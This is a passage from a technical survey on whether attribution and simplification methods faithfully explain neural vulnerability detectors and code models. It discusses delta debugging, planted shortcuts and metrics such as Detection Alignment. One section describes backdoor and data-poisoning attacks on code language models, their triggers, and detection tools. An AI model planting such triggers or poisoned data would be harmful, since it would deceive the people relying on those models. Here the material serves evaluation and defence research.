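Bhusal and colleagues also asked security experts what they thought of the explanations, which the earlier study had not done. The experts found them hard to use, and the researchers call for more coherence between explanations and expert knowledge. Following that advice would be risky for VulDeePecker, because the explanation that best fits expert knowledge is about buffer sizes, which the network had no access to.

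## Direct tests: shrinking the program and planting a known cause

Token scores are indirect evidence about a detector, since someone still has to show that they match what the network used. Researchers can test a detector without token scores by cutting a flagged program down to the smallest piece that the detector still labels "vulnerable" and checking whether that piece contains the flaw. They can also train a classifier on data with a deliberate shortcut, so that they know what the classifier relies on and can see which attribution methods find it.

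### Delta debugging

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, shortened programs with delta debugging, an algorithm from software testing. Its original purpose was to simplify bug reports for the Mozilla browser, many of which contained long web pages with only a few lines that mattered. Suneja and colleagues put a vulnerability detector in place of the browser and the label "vulnerable" in place of the crash. The search runs as follows:

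1. Split the program into n parts, starting with n = 2.
2. Run the detector on each part alone. If one gets the label "vulnerable", keep only that part and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, run the detector on the program with one part missing at a time. If the label survives, drop that part for good and continue with n − 1 parts.
4. If that fails too, double n to make the parts smaller. Stop when the parts are single tokens and none of them can go.

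Suneja and colleagues also required every shortened version to compile, because the networks were trained on valid programs. Each version had to contain either the original flaw or no flaw, so that the search could not introduce a new one. They checked for flaws with Infer, a conventional program analyser, and compared line numbers instead where Infer disagreed with the known flaw.

Here is a short C example, with whole statements as the smallest parts:

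```c
char buf[10];     // A
int n = 3;        // B
int i = 12;       // C
buf[i] = 'X';     // D
```

Statement D writes outside the array. Suppose a detector has learned to label code "vulnerable" whenever it contains a character array and an integer variable set to 10 or more.

| Parts | Versions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AB, CD | AB gets "harmless"; CD doesn't compile without `buf` |
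| 4 | A, B, C, D | None compiles and gets "vulnerable" |
| 4 | BCD, ACD | BCD doesn't compile; ACD gets "vulnerable", so B goes |
| 3 | A, C, D, CD, AD | None compiles and gets "vulnerable" |
| 3 | AC | Gets "vulnerable", so D goes |
| 2 | A, C | Both get "harmless", so the search stops |

The remaining program declares an array, sets a number and does nothing with either. It is harmless, but the detector still classifies it as vulnerable, so the faulty write was not necessary for that label.

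Suneja and colleagues found a real case like this in a convolutional network with an F1 score of 97%. The program reserved space for ten wide characters and copied eleven into it in a loop. The minimal version kept both arrays but had an empty loop, and the network still labeled it vulnerable. For another program, the minimal version kept the overflowing write, which they counted in the detector's favour.

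### How far recall falls

Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a detector finds. Suneja and colleagues defined a stricter version, Signal-aware Recall, that counts a find only if the flaw survives in the minimal program:

Signal-aware Recall = TP′ / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of vulnerable programs the detector finds, FN is the number it misses, and TP′ is the number it finds whose minimal version still contains the flaw. If every detection depended on the flaw, the two measures would be equal.

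They trained three networks on each of three datasets. The convolutional network treated the code as a picture, the recurrent network treated it as a sequence, and the graph network treated it as a graph of connected statements and values. The s-bAbI dataset has almost 475,000 generated functions, and its only type of flaw is the buffer overflow. The second dataset has 118,000 functions, with many types of flaw, from Juliet, a collection of artificial test cases. The third has 6,728 functions from real projects on GitHub, such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The last column of the table below is the second figure divided by the first.

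| Dataset | Network | Recall (%) | Signal-aware Recall (%) | Finds that keep the flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 95.4 | 58.4 | 61 |
| s-bAbI | Recurrent | 95.9 | 59.6 | 62 |
| s-bAbI | Graph | 99.7 | 62.7 | 63 |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 99.9 | 77.0 | 77 |
| Juliet | Recurrent | 98.6 | 76.0 | 77 |
| Juliet | Graph | 99.9 | 76.8 | 77 |
| GitHub | Convolutional | 54.9 | 46.2 | 84 |
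| GitHub | Recurrent | 61.8 | 52.4 | 85 |
| GitHub | Graph | 69.8 | 60.8 | 87 |

In nearly four out of ten cases where a network detected a flaw in s-bAbI, the program could be shrunk until the flaw was gone without changing the label. The flaw also tended to survive shrinking in the same programs for all three networks, with an overlap of 91% on s-bAbI and 97% on Juliet. Suneja and colleagues did not expect this from such different designs, and suspect that all three networks learned the same quirks of the artificial data.

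The flaw seems to survive the search most often in the real code. This is more likely due to luck than to better recognition of flaws, because the networks' accuracy there was only 57% to 60%. The search removed less than half of each program on average, and Suneja and colleagues don't report how often a random cut of the same size would leave the flaw in. Some programs also failed to compile in the researchers' Linux setup, so the search could not shorten them. This affected 13% of the flawed programs that the convolutional network found in the GitHub code. An unshortened program still contains its flaw, so it presumably counts as a success.

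### Simplifying code that need not compile

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification*, applied delta debugging to other tasks at about the same time. Two of their networks, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predict the name of a Java method from its body. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, look for places in Python code where the programmer used the wrong variable.

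The Java networks can only process code that parses, and the search removed about 62% of the tokens on average. The Python networks accept any sequence of tokens, so Rabin and colleagues let the search produce nonsense. The variables had to stay because they were the possible answers, but the search removed 94% of the removable tokens for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer. The requirement to compile probably explains much of the difference from Suneja and colleagues' 39% to 46%, though the tasks also differ.

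Code2Vec correctly predicted the name `onCreate` for a Java method that sets up a screen in an Android app. A programmer could infer the name from the Android-specific calls, or from the line that calls the parent class's version of the method. The search reduced the method, character by character, to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and Code2Vec still predicted the right name with a score of 0.79. The reduced method has no Android calls or reference to the parent class, so the network needed only a call with the same name as the method.

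Averaged over all the networks, the search removed 62.9% of the input for correct predictions and 64.8% for incorrect ones, so a short minimal program does not distinguish good predictions from bad ones. The remaining clues can also be sensible. One Python function, with a bug planted for the dataset, passes the variable `mtime` to a call before assigning it a value. The recurrent network's minimal version kept the call, while the transformer's kept the later line that assigns the value, and either is a reasonable sign of the mistake. Rabin and colleagues accept that such shortcuts capture real programming patterns, but they worry that the networks ignore almost everything else.

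They also compared the minimal programs with attention. Between 64% and 86% of the tokens in a minimal program were among those with the most attention. The highest figure, for the transformer, may be partly due to the rule that the variables had to stay.

### What a minimal program proves

The tokens in a minimal program are sufficient for the label, but the network may also have used other tokens in the full program. For example, the toy detector from the beginning labels an input "attack" if it contains a quote or the word OR. The input `id=7' OR 1=1` splits into eight tokens, and delta debugging first tests the halves `id = 7 '` and `OR 1 = 1`. Both get the label "attack". If the search keeps the left half, it narrows that to `7 '` and then to the quote alone, and if it keeps the right half, it ends with OR alone. Either token is sufficient, but each result omits the other one, which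 the detector uses just as much.

This happens with trained networks too. Code2Vec predicted the name `main` for another Java method. When Rabin and colleagues' search removed whole units of syntax, it left an empty method with a parameter called `args`. When it removed single characters, it left a call to `Main` in the body. The network could predict the name from either the parameter or the call, and neither minimal program shows how much each contributed to the prediction on the full method.

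The same problem affects Signal-aware Recall. Suneja and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds, because a still smaller program might exist without the flaw. But a detector could recognise both the flaw and a shortcut, and assign the label when either is present. If the search ended on the shortcut, the result would lower the detector's score even though it can recognise the flaw. A low value therefore shows that the detector often gives the same label without the flaw, which is serious for a security tool, but it doesn't show that the network has learned nothing about vulnerabilities.

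A separate experiment is needed to find out what the label depends on in the full program. In an example from Suneja and colleagues, a graph network with an F1 score of 99% changed its prediction to "harmless" after they deleted `< a` from the condition `if (b < a)`. The condition was true either way, and the overflow still happened.

### Broken code as unfamiliar input

In any deletion test, the score may fall because the altered code is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), not because the missing tokens mattered. Minimal programs have the same problem. If a detector tends to label strange code "vulnerable", a search that keeps whatever gets that label will drift towards strange code. Requiring the code to compile helps only partly, because some code that compiles is still strange. For example, few programmers write an empty endless loop between two array declarations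 and the end of a function.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), several of whom had also worked on VulDeePecker, tried to solve the problem in *Robin* by training networks on incomplete programs. In their method, also called Robin, an interpreter network selects a program's ten most important features. Two copies of the classifier's architecture, called approximators, then learn to predict the label, one from these ten features and the other from all the rest. Incomplete programs are normal input for the approximators, so unfamiliar input is not the reason if they do badly without a feature.

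Training alternates between two steps. The approximators first reduce their own errors, Lₛ for the selected features and Lᵤ for the rest. The interpreter then adjusts its selection to minimise

Lₛ − Lᵤ + L_diff

so that the selected features predict the label well and the remaining ones predict it badly. L_diff is a penalty for instability. The researchers rewrite each program without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, and the penalty grows when the interpreter selects different features in the two versions. A last stage trains the interpreter on numerical blends of original and rewritten programs.

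They tested Robin on two classifiers, one that identifies which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ file and one that identifies which of 104 exercises a C program solves. They compared it with random selection, LIME, LEMNA and a method by Zou and colleagues that alters features and observes how the prediction changes. The first four columns below give the percentage of programs for which the selected features alone led to the same prediction as the whole program. The "original" columns use the original classifier to predict from the selected features, and the "retrained" columns use a copy trained on selected features. Stability is the overlap between the features selected before and after a program is rewritten, where 1 means identical.

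| Method | Author, original | Author, retrained | Exercise, original | Exercise, retrained | Stability, author | Stability, exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| LEMNA | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Zou and colleagues | 33.3 | 69.6 | 18.8 | 31.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Robin | 13.7 | 92.7 | 20.7 | 83.7 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

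Robin's impressive retrained figures come from a different network than the one that needs explaining. The original classifier gave its usual answer from Robin's ten features for only 14% of the C++ files, compared with 33% for Zou and colleagues' method. The low figure may be due to unfamiliar input, which is the premise behind Robin. But the interpreter sees the entire program before it selects features, so its selection could itself reveal the answer to a network trained alongside it, and the retrained figures can't rule this out.

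Stability scores can also mislead, because an interpreter that selected the same ten features for every program would score a perfect 1. Removing both the penalty and the blending lowered Robin's stability on the author classifier only from 0.93 to 0.91, so most of the stability seems to come from using one trained interpreter for all programs, whereas LIME fits a new formula to each. When Li and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers of the author classifier with simpler ones, Robin's stability fell to 0.33, just above the 0.31 for Zou and colleagues' method.

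To measure the influence of unfamiliar input directly, Li and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked lowest and compared the original classifier's accuracy with that of a retrained one. The average accuracy gap on the author classifier was 0.103 for Robin, 0.136 for LEMNA and 0.099 for random selection. Robin reduces the problem compared with LEMNA, but no more than random selection does. They did not test Robin on a vulnerability detector or on pre-trained models such as CodeBERT.

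### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can avoid deletion if they decide in advance what the classifier will rely on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They had in mind cases like sentiment classifiers that learn to look for a rating such as "7 / 10" in a film review and ignore most of the review.

They invented tokens that did not appear in their datasets, inserted them into copies of ordinary texts, and set the labels to match. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the "token in context" version, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both tokens are present and the one that comes first determines the label.

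Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts whose labels followed the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also scattered single special tokens among ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the tokens would not be unfamiliar to the classifiers.

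They then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking. These are the results on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
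| Gradient, vector average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the length of the plain gradient vector works best. Saturation should make gradients small, but they are rarely exactly zero in a trained network, and a ranking needs only their relative sizes. Averaging the vector's components instead ruins the result, presumably because positive and negative components cancel. On the LSTM, the vector length typically finds only one token of a pair, and the methods that multiply by the input do much better. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections,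 which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies instead of 100, especially on long texts. Increasing the steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, but changing the baseline made a large difference for BERT. Precision on the ordered pair was 0.14 with padding tokens, the baseline that Pintore and colleagues mention for code. Longer texts were generally harder. Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM, but its precision on the token in context fell to 0.35 on long film reviews. All the figures come from one training run per model, so small differences may not mean much.

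The VulDeePecker study's recommendation may not apply to transformers. VulDeePecker is a recurrent network, and integrated gradients also find most of the planted tokens in the LSTM, which is also recurrent. But many newer detectors are transformers like BERT, where integrated gradients with the usual zero baseline did worse than measuring the gradient's length.

Planted causes can also be used to check the deletion test. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that plain gradients found most types of planted words fairly well but ranked at the bottom on most quality metrics. It also reports that, for some types of planted words, even explanations found by searching directly for the best possible metric scores missed the words that determined the label.

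A method can also make the opposite error and highlight something the classifier doesn't use. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for this by inserting a meaningless word such as "peach" into test sentences with a particular label, to see whether explanations mark the word as important just because it coincides with that label. With images, Kumari and colleagues moved a planted patch to a place where it no longer changed the label, and integrated gradients still marked it as important. They consider this an error, although a patch can change the score without changing the label.

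### Planted triggers in code models

Experiments on code usually plant the cause with a backdoor attack. In such an attack, an attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In a test of explanations, the trigger serves as the planted shortcut.

Hussain, Rabin and Ahmed (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, removed parts of the input and measured how the model's confidence changed. A model with a backdoor depends heavily on the trigger, so removing it changes the confidence sharply. Their method, OSeqL, includes a human reviewer, and they report that it can detect inputs containing triggers with almost 100% recall. Removing parts one at a time failed on the toy detector, but it works here because nothing else in the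 program has the same effect as the trigger. Natural shortcuts in a vulnerability dataset may well have substitutes, such as several tokens that all occur in the same family of test programs.

Finding a complete trigger is harder than detecting that one exists. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) describes a tool, CodeDetector, that recovered individual tokens of the more elaborate triggers but never a whole one. In one case it returned `testo` and `init`, and then also flagged clean programs that contained those words. When a language model wrote a different trigger for each program, CodeDetector found only tokens common in such generated code.

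*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) makes a broader comparison of methods, using image classifiers. Gradient-based methods tended to find triggers better, while methods that integrate along a path were more consistent across datasets. Making the trigger more visible did not help the methods find it, which suggests that what stands out to a person is a poor guide to what an attribution will highlight.

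*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies attribution to the internal features of language models with a planted backdoor that produces French. Some late-layer features received high attribution because they help write the French output, but changing them did not control the backdoor. The paper therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that switch features off or strengthen them.

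Most planted causes are words or patches, which suits methods that score words and patches. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) includes a model triggered by the length of its input, and for that model integrated gradients spread over a region of the text instead of settling on one word. Rabin and colleagues expect program simplification to have a similar difficulty if a network relies on the number of lines. A vulnerability detector could easily learn to rely on length if the flawed functions in its training data were longer than the harmless ones, and an analyst who looked only at highlighted tokens would have trouble recognising this. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that complex shortcuts remain particularly hard to find with standard attribution software, and that someone who knows the subject still has to judge which highlighted features are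 spurious.

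## Do vulnerability detectors look at the vulnerable lines?

When researchers plant a trigger, they know in advance what an explanation should highlight. For flaws in real software they don't know this, but they can infer it from the repair, because the lines a programmer changed to remove a flaw are presumably where the flaw was. If a detector recognises the flaw, an attribution of the label "vulnerable" should highlight mostly those lines.

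Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, used such highlights for localisation, or finding the faulty lines. LineVul is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned to label whole C and C++ functions. It ranks the lines of a flagged function by attention, which Pintore and colleagues note comes from the first layer only. An earlier detector, IVDetect, returned a group of connected statements, and *Vulnerability Detection with Fine grained Interpretations* (2021) reports that its top five included the right statements in 67% of cases. Fu and Tantithamthavorn objected that a programmer still has to search the group. In one function with a wrong variable type on line 9, IVDetect returned lines 5, 7, 8 and 9, while LineVul picked out line 9.

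Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested LineVul on BigVul, a dataset of 188,636 functions from 348 open-source projects. BigVul's creators collected the code changes that fixed vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE database, which gave 10,900 vulnerable functions. LineVul reached an F1 score of 0.91, with precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.86. In 65% of cases, a vulnerable line was among the ten with the most attention. The median number of harmless lines ranked above the first vulnerable one was 1, compared with 3 to 4 for other methods. Attention also located flaws better than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SHAP, so they recommended attention for future work. In Monash University's *Unglitching the system*, Tantithamthavorn said that LineVul could locate vulnerabilities "down to the exact line of code".

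The 65% is hard to judge without knowing how long the functions are. If three lines of a 20-line function are vulnerable, a random order puts at least one of them in the top ten about 90% of the time. With three vulnerable lines in a 100-line function, this falls to 27%. First-layer attention could also lead a programmer to the right line without faithfully explaining the label, because the label depends on the eleven later layers too.

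### Highlighted tokens and repaired lines

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, compared ten explanation methods on seven detectors, including VulDeePecker and IVDetect. Five methods score tokens, and five score statements in a graph of the program. None of the detectors was a transformer.

They measured each method in two ways. Fidelity is the fall in the detector's score in a deletion test. Coverage compares the highlights with annotated lines:

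coverage = |highlighted ∩ annotated| / |annotated|

The annotations for SARD, the collection of artificial test programs, mark both triggering lines, where the error happens, and fixing lines, which the repaired version changes. In one program, the buffer `data` has room for 50 characters, and a later `memmove` call copies 99 characters out of it. The `memmove` call is the triggering line, and the fixing lines are the three that set up `data` with the number 50, which the repaired version changes to 100. BigVul has annotations only for fixing lines.

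These are the results for VulDeePecker when each method highlights seven tokens:

| Method | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage of fixing lines, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Coverage of fixing lines, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
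| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Random tokens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest possible coverage | – | 0.83 | – | 0.23 |

The methods are far better than chance at finding tokens that affect the score, but hardly better than chance at finding the repaired lines. The graph-based methods had the same problem, and most of them covered fewer triggering lines than a random selection did. When GNNExplainer was applied to IVDetect on SARD, its fidelity was 74% to 92%, but its coverage was 7% to 64% for triggering lines and 18% to 66% for fixing lines.

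The repair for a flaw in the file-transfer program curl changed one line from `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. A detector called Reveal correctly flagged the function, but none of the five graph-based methods highlighted that line, and the lines they did highlight differed from method to method.

Fidelity tests whether an explanation is faithful to the detector, and coverage tests whether it is plausible. If a detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should have high fidelity and low coverage, which is the pattern in the table. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, but the result counts at least as much against the detectors as against the explanations, though the altered code used to measure fidelity is an out-of-distribution input.

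### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues carried the comparison over to transformers and reduced it to a single number, Detection Alignment. Let r_l be the relevance of line l (the sum of its token scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and let g_l be 1 if the line is annotated as vulnerable and 0 if it is not. Then

Detection Alignment = Σ min(r_l, g_l) / Σ max(r_l, g_l)

where both sums run over all lines. This is a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union. "Fuzzy" means that a line can belong to the set of relevant lines to a degree, such as 0.3. The measure is 1 if the annotated lines have relevance 1 and all others have 0. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses count as 0 in the average.

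They fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, the last of which has six layers that read the input and six that produce output. They trained each model on each of three datasets, BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul, making nine detectors. Devign has 27,318 functions, almost half of them vulnerable, from GitHub changes that its creators selected by security keywords and then checked by hand. PrimeVul has 235,768 functions, of which 6,968 are vulnerable. Its creators merged several older collections, removed duplicates, corrected labels and fixed cases where training data was newer than test data.

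All nine detectors took the same test, on 18,864 BigVul functions, about 1,000 of them vulnerable. Pintore and colleagues calculated relevance from attention in the first and last layers, from AttnLRP (the form of relevance propagation for transformers) and from integrated gradients. These are the results for the detectors trained on BigVul and Devign:

| Training data | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
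|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

Even the two detectors with F1 scores above 0.9 have a Detection Alignment of only 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues infer that most of the correct labels were based on non-vulnerable lines, and that the detectors rely on shortcuts.

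Pintore and colleagues illustrate this with a function that builds a file path. The annotated line calls `strcpy`, which can write past the end of a block of memory if the name it copies is too long. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly labeled the function vulnerable, but most of the relevance was on other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`. Detection Alignment was 0.0421. In the Devign data, `memcpy` appears in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36, so they suggest that the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

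The counts alone don't establish that shortcut. A word helps predict the label only if it is more common in vulnerable functions than in harmless ones, and Pintore and colleagues don't report how many harmless functions contain `memcpy`. It is a common C function, so it may be just as frequent in those. A better test would replace the `memcpy` call with equivalent code and check whether the label changes. The low count for `strcpy` is more informative, because 36 vulnerable examples give a network little chance to learn that the function is dangerous.

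### How low is 0.12?

Detection Alignment can be low even when an attribution ranks the lines perfectly. Suppose one line of a 20-line function is vulnerable and has relevance 1, while each of the others has 0.3. The vulnerable line is clearly first, and a programmer would find it immediately. The calculation gives

1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 1 / 6.7 ≈ 0.15

because the small values on the other 19 lines add up. The `strcpy` example has the same problem. Its two sums are 0.3538 and 8.3921, so the annotated line had a relevance of about 0.35. If it had been 1 and everything else had stayed the same, Detection Alignment would have risen only to 1/8.39, or 0.12.

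Pintore and colleagues don't report a random baseline, which would show how much of the measured value is due to chance. As a rough estimate, if three of 20 lines are annotated and every line has an average relevance of 0.3 whether it is vulnerable or not, Detection Alignment is about 0.9/8.1, or 0.11. In that case, the measured values would mean that the highlights are unrelated to the flaw. If only one line in 20 is annotated, the same values are not far below those of a perfect ranking. The averages aren't enough to tell which case is more typical.

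The Devign results add to this doubt. Labeling every function in the test set vulnerable would give an F1 score of about 0.10, and the Devign-trained detectors score barely higher. Yet their Detection Alignment is about the same as that of detectors with F1 scores above 0.9, and it is mostly higher under AttnLRP and integrated gradients. Either the accurate detectors don't rely on the annotated lines for their accuracy, or Detection Alignment isn't sensitive enough to show that they do.

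Scoring missed functions as zero makes detectors even harder to compare. If LineVul's recall was 0.86, as in Fu and Tantithamthavorn's test, leaving out the missed functions would raise its average only from 0.121 to 0.14. CodeBERT's F1 score was 0.40, so its recall could be as low as 0.25. Its average over the functions it flagged would then be about 0.5, far better than LineVul's. Pintore and colleagues report neither recall nor an average over flagged functions alone.

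The zeros also don't explain the PrimeVul results. CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul had an F1 score of 0.17, so it must have found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. If those functions had a Detection Alignment of about 0.1, as elsewhere, the overall average would be at least 0.009. The reported average is 0.00004 with first-layer attention and 0.0001 with integrated gradients. Something else must have lowered it, and Pintore and colleagues don't explain what.

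The detectors also read at most 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the vulnerable test functions (about 40%) were longer, so the annotated line in those functions may lie past the cutoff. But this can't fully explain the low values, because even if all 426 functions counted as 0, LineVul's average over the rest would be only about 0.2.

### Annotations taken from repairs

Detection Alignment can be low because the detector relies on a shortcut, because the attribution method misses what the detector relies on, or because the annotation marks the wrong lines.

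For transformers, the attribution method may well be a cause of the low Detection Alignment. Integrated gradients with a padding baseline missed most of the planted tokens when Bastings and colleagues tested the method on BERT. All four of Pintore and colleagues' methods give low Detection Alignment, but they may not highlight the same lines, since many different wrong lines would give the same average. Pintore and colleagues note that tests of attribution methods could help separate a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation.

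The annotations come from comparing a vulnerable function with its repaired version. This works well when the repair replaces a faulty line, but many flaws are missing code, such as a check on input length. The vulnerable function then has no line to mark, or only neighbouring lines that the programmer happened to edit. For BigVul, Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted lines connected to the change by data or control flow. A repair may also include unrelated clean-up, so harmless lines would be marked as vulnerable.

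Even a correctly marked line rarely contains all the evidence. A call to `strcpy` is dangerous only if the block of memory it writes to is too small, and an earlier line reserves that memory. If a detector compares the two lines, the earlier one should receive some relevance, which would lower the detector's Detection Alignment if only the call is annotated. In Cheng and colleagues' `memmove` example, the triggering line and the fixing lines don't overlap, so a detector could score perfectly on one annotation and zero on the other.

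Some of the labels on whole functions are also wrong. Pintore and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 24% of Devign's vulnerable labels to be accurate, and PrimeVul excludes Devign because many of Devign's changes had nothing to do with security. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit of several real-world datasets that found error rates between 20% and 71%, and warn that BigVul has inaccurate labels too. If a function labeled vulnerable has no flaw, there is no correct line for an explanation to highlight.

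### Repaired functions

Researchers can test a detector without attribution methods or line annotations by giving it the repaired version of a function it has flagged. If the flaw caused the label, the label should change.

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Look-Alike Innocent and Vulnerable Code by Subtle Semantic Representation Learning*, ran this test with BigVul. The repairs there are small: 52.6% change at most five lines, and 46% change fewer than 100 characters. They compared four existing detectors with their own, SVulD, on 526 vulnerable functions and the repaired versions. SVulD learns from comparisons between functions, so that small differences in text can lead to different labels. They report recall and the share of repaired functions that each detector cleared, from which the second column below follows:

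| Detector | Vulnerable functions flagged (%) | Repaired functions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Devign's own detector | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Reveal | 35.4 | 43.5 |
| IVDetect | 54.0 | 60.3 |
| LineVul | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| SVulD | 41.4 | 39.4 |

LineVul flagged about 326 of the vulnerable functions and 324 of the repaired ones. Reveal and IVDetect flagged the repaired functions more often. Ni and colleagues present SVulD's result as an improvement because it cleared 60.6% of the repaired functions, compared with 38.4% for LineVul. But SVulD flags fewer functions of both kinds, and its rates for vulnerable and repaired functions are almost as close together as LineVul's.

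This is stronger evidence against the detectors than low Detection Alignment, because it doesn't depend on where an attribution method assigns relevance. Whatever led LineVul to flag these functions mostly remained after the repair. It could be a sensible warning sign, such as complicated memory handling, but a programmer can't use it to determine whether the repaired code is safe.

Ni and colleagues' LineVul was also much less accurate than the original, with an F1 score of 0.272 compared with the published 0.91. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Ni and colleagues had removed duplicates and functions that their software couldn't parse, and had trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions. The drop still suggests that the published score depends partly on the particular version of BigVul.

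Most flaws in SARD have a standard repair, so a detector could memorise the repair without learning to recognise the flaw. Cheng and colleagues therefore wrote their own repairs for 100 vulnerable programs of each of six types, using only tokens that already occurred in the dataset. In the `memmove` example, instead of enlarging `data`, they shrank the destination or copied only 50 characters. The seven detectors correctly classified only 10% to 32% of these repaired programs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than with the standard repairs.

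The detectors therefore respond to the fixing lines in SARD, but apparently because they recognise familiar text. An explanation could highlight `new char[50]` and match the annotation perfectly even if the detector can't recognise a buffer overflow. High Detection Alignment wouldn't rule this out either.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence that DeepWuKong, another detector that replaces variable names with numbered placeholders, used the numbers as a shortcut. A fault in the preprocessing gave the same variable different numbers in a vulnerable program and its repaired version. When the researchers changed the numbering, DeepWuKong mislabeled both. A line-based measure might miss this shortcut, because the placeholder could well be on a fixing line.

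To test whether cleaner training data changes the explanations, they also retrained four detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that had the same number of lines and differed in little but the repair. They compared the explanations before and after retraining for three of the four. For Reveal, coverage of the fixing lines by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, rose from 0.40 to 0.68 with seven highlighted statements. For TokenLSTM, a recurrent network, SHAP's coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.34. Hiding the fixing lines lowered the retrained TokenLSTM's score by 0.59, while hiding the triggering lines lowered it by only 0.11. That makes sense, since the triggering lines are usually the same in both versions.

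But GNNExplainer's coverage for Reveal barely changed, and coverage for PGExplainer, a related method, fell from 0.65 to 0.50. If the retrained detector does rely more on the fixing lines, these two methods failed to show it. Both the detectors and the explanations therefore probably contributed to the low coverage in the earlier tests.

### Training detectors to find the line

LineVul's training uses only labels for whole functions, so nothing in it rewards attention to the vulnerable lines. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning*, trained a detector called WAVES to locate vulnerable statements without line annotations. It relies on the fact that a vulnerable function has at least one vulnerable statement and a harmless function has none.

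WAVES runs the code through a transformer and combines the token vectors of each statement in two ways, by taking the largest value in each position and by taking the average. A linear classifier scores each version, and a weighted sum of the two scores becomes the statement's score. During training, WAVES gives the k highest-scoring statements the label of the whole function, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. Early on, many of the statements labeled vulnerable are harmless, but similar statements also appear in harmless functions, and training on those gradually lowers their scores. Once trained, WAVES flags a function if it flags any statement in it.

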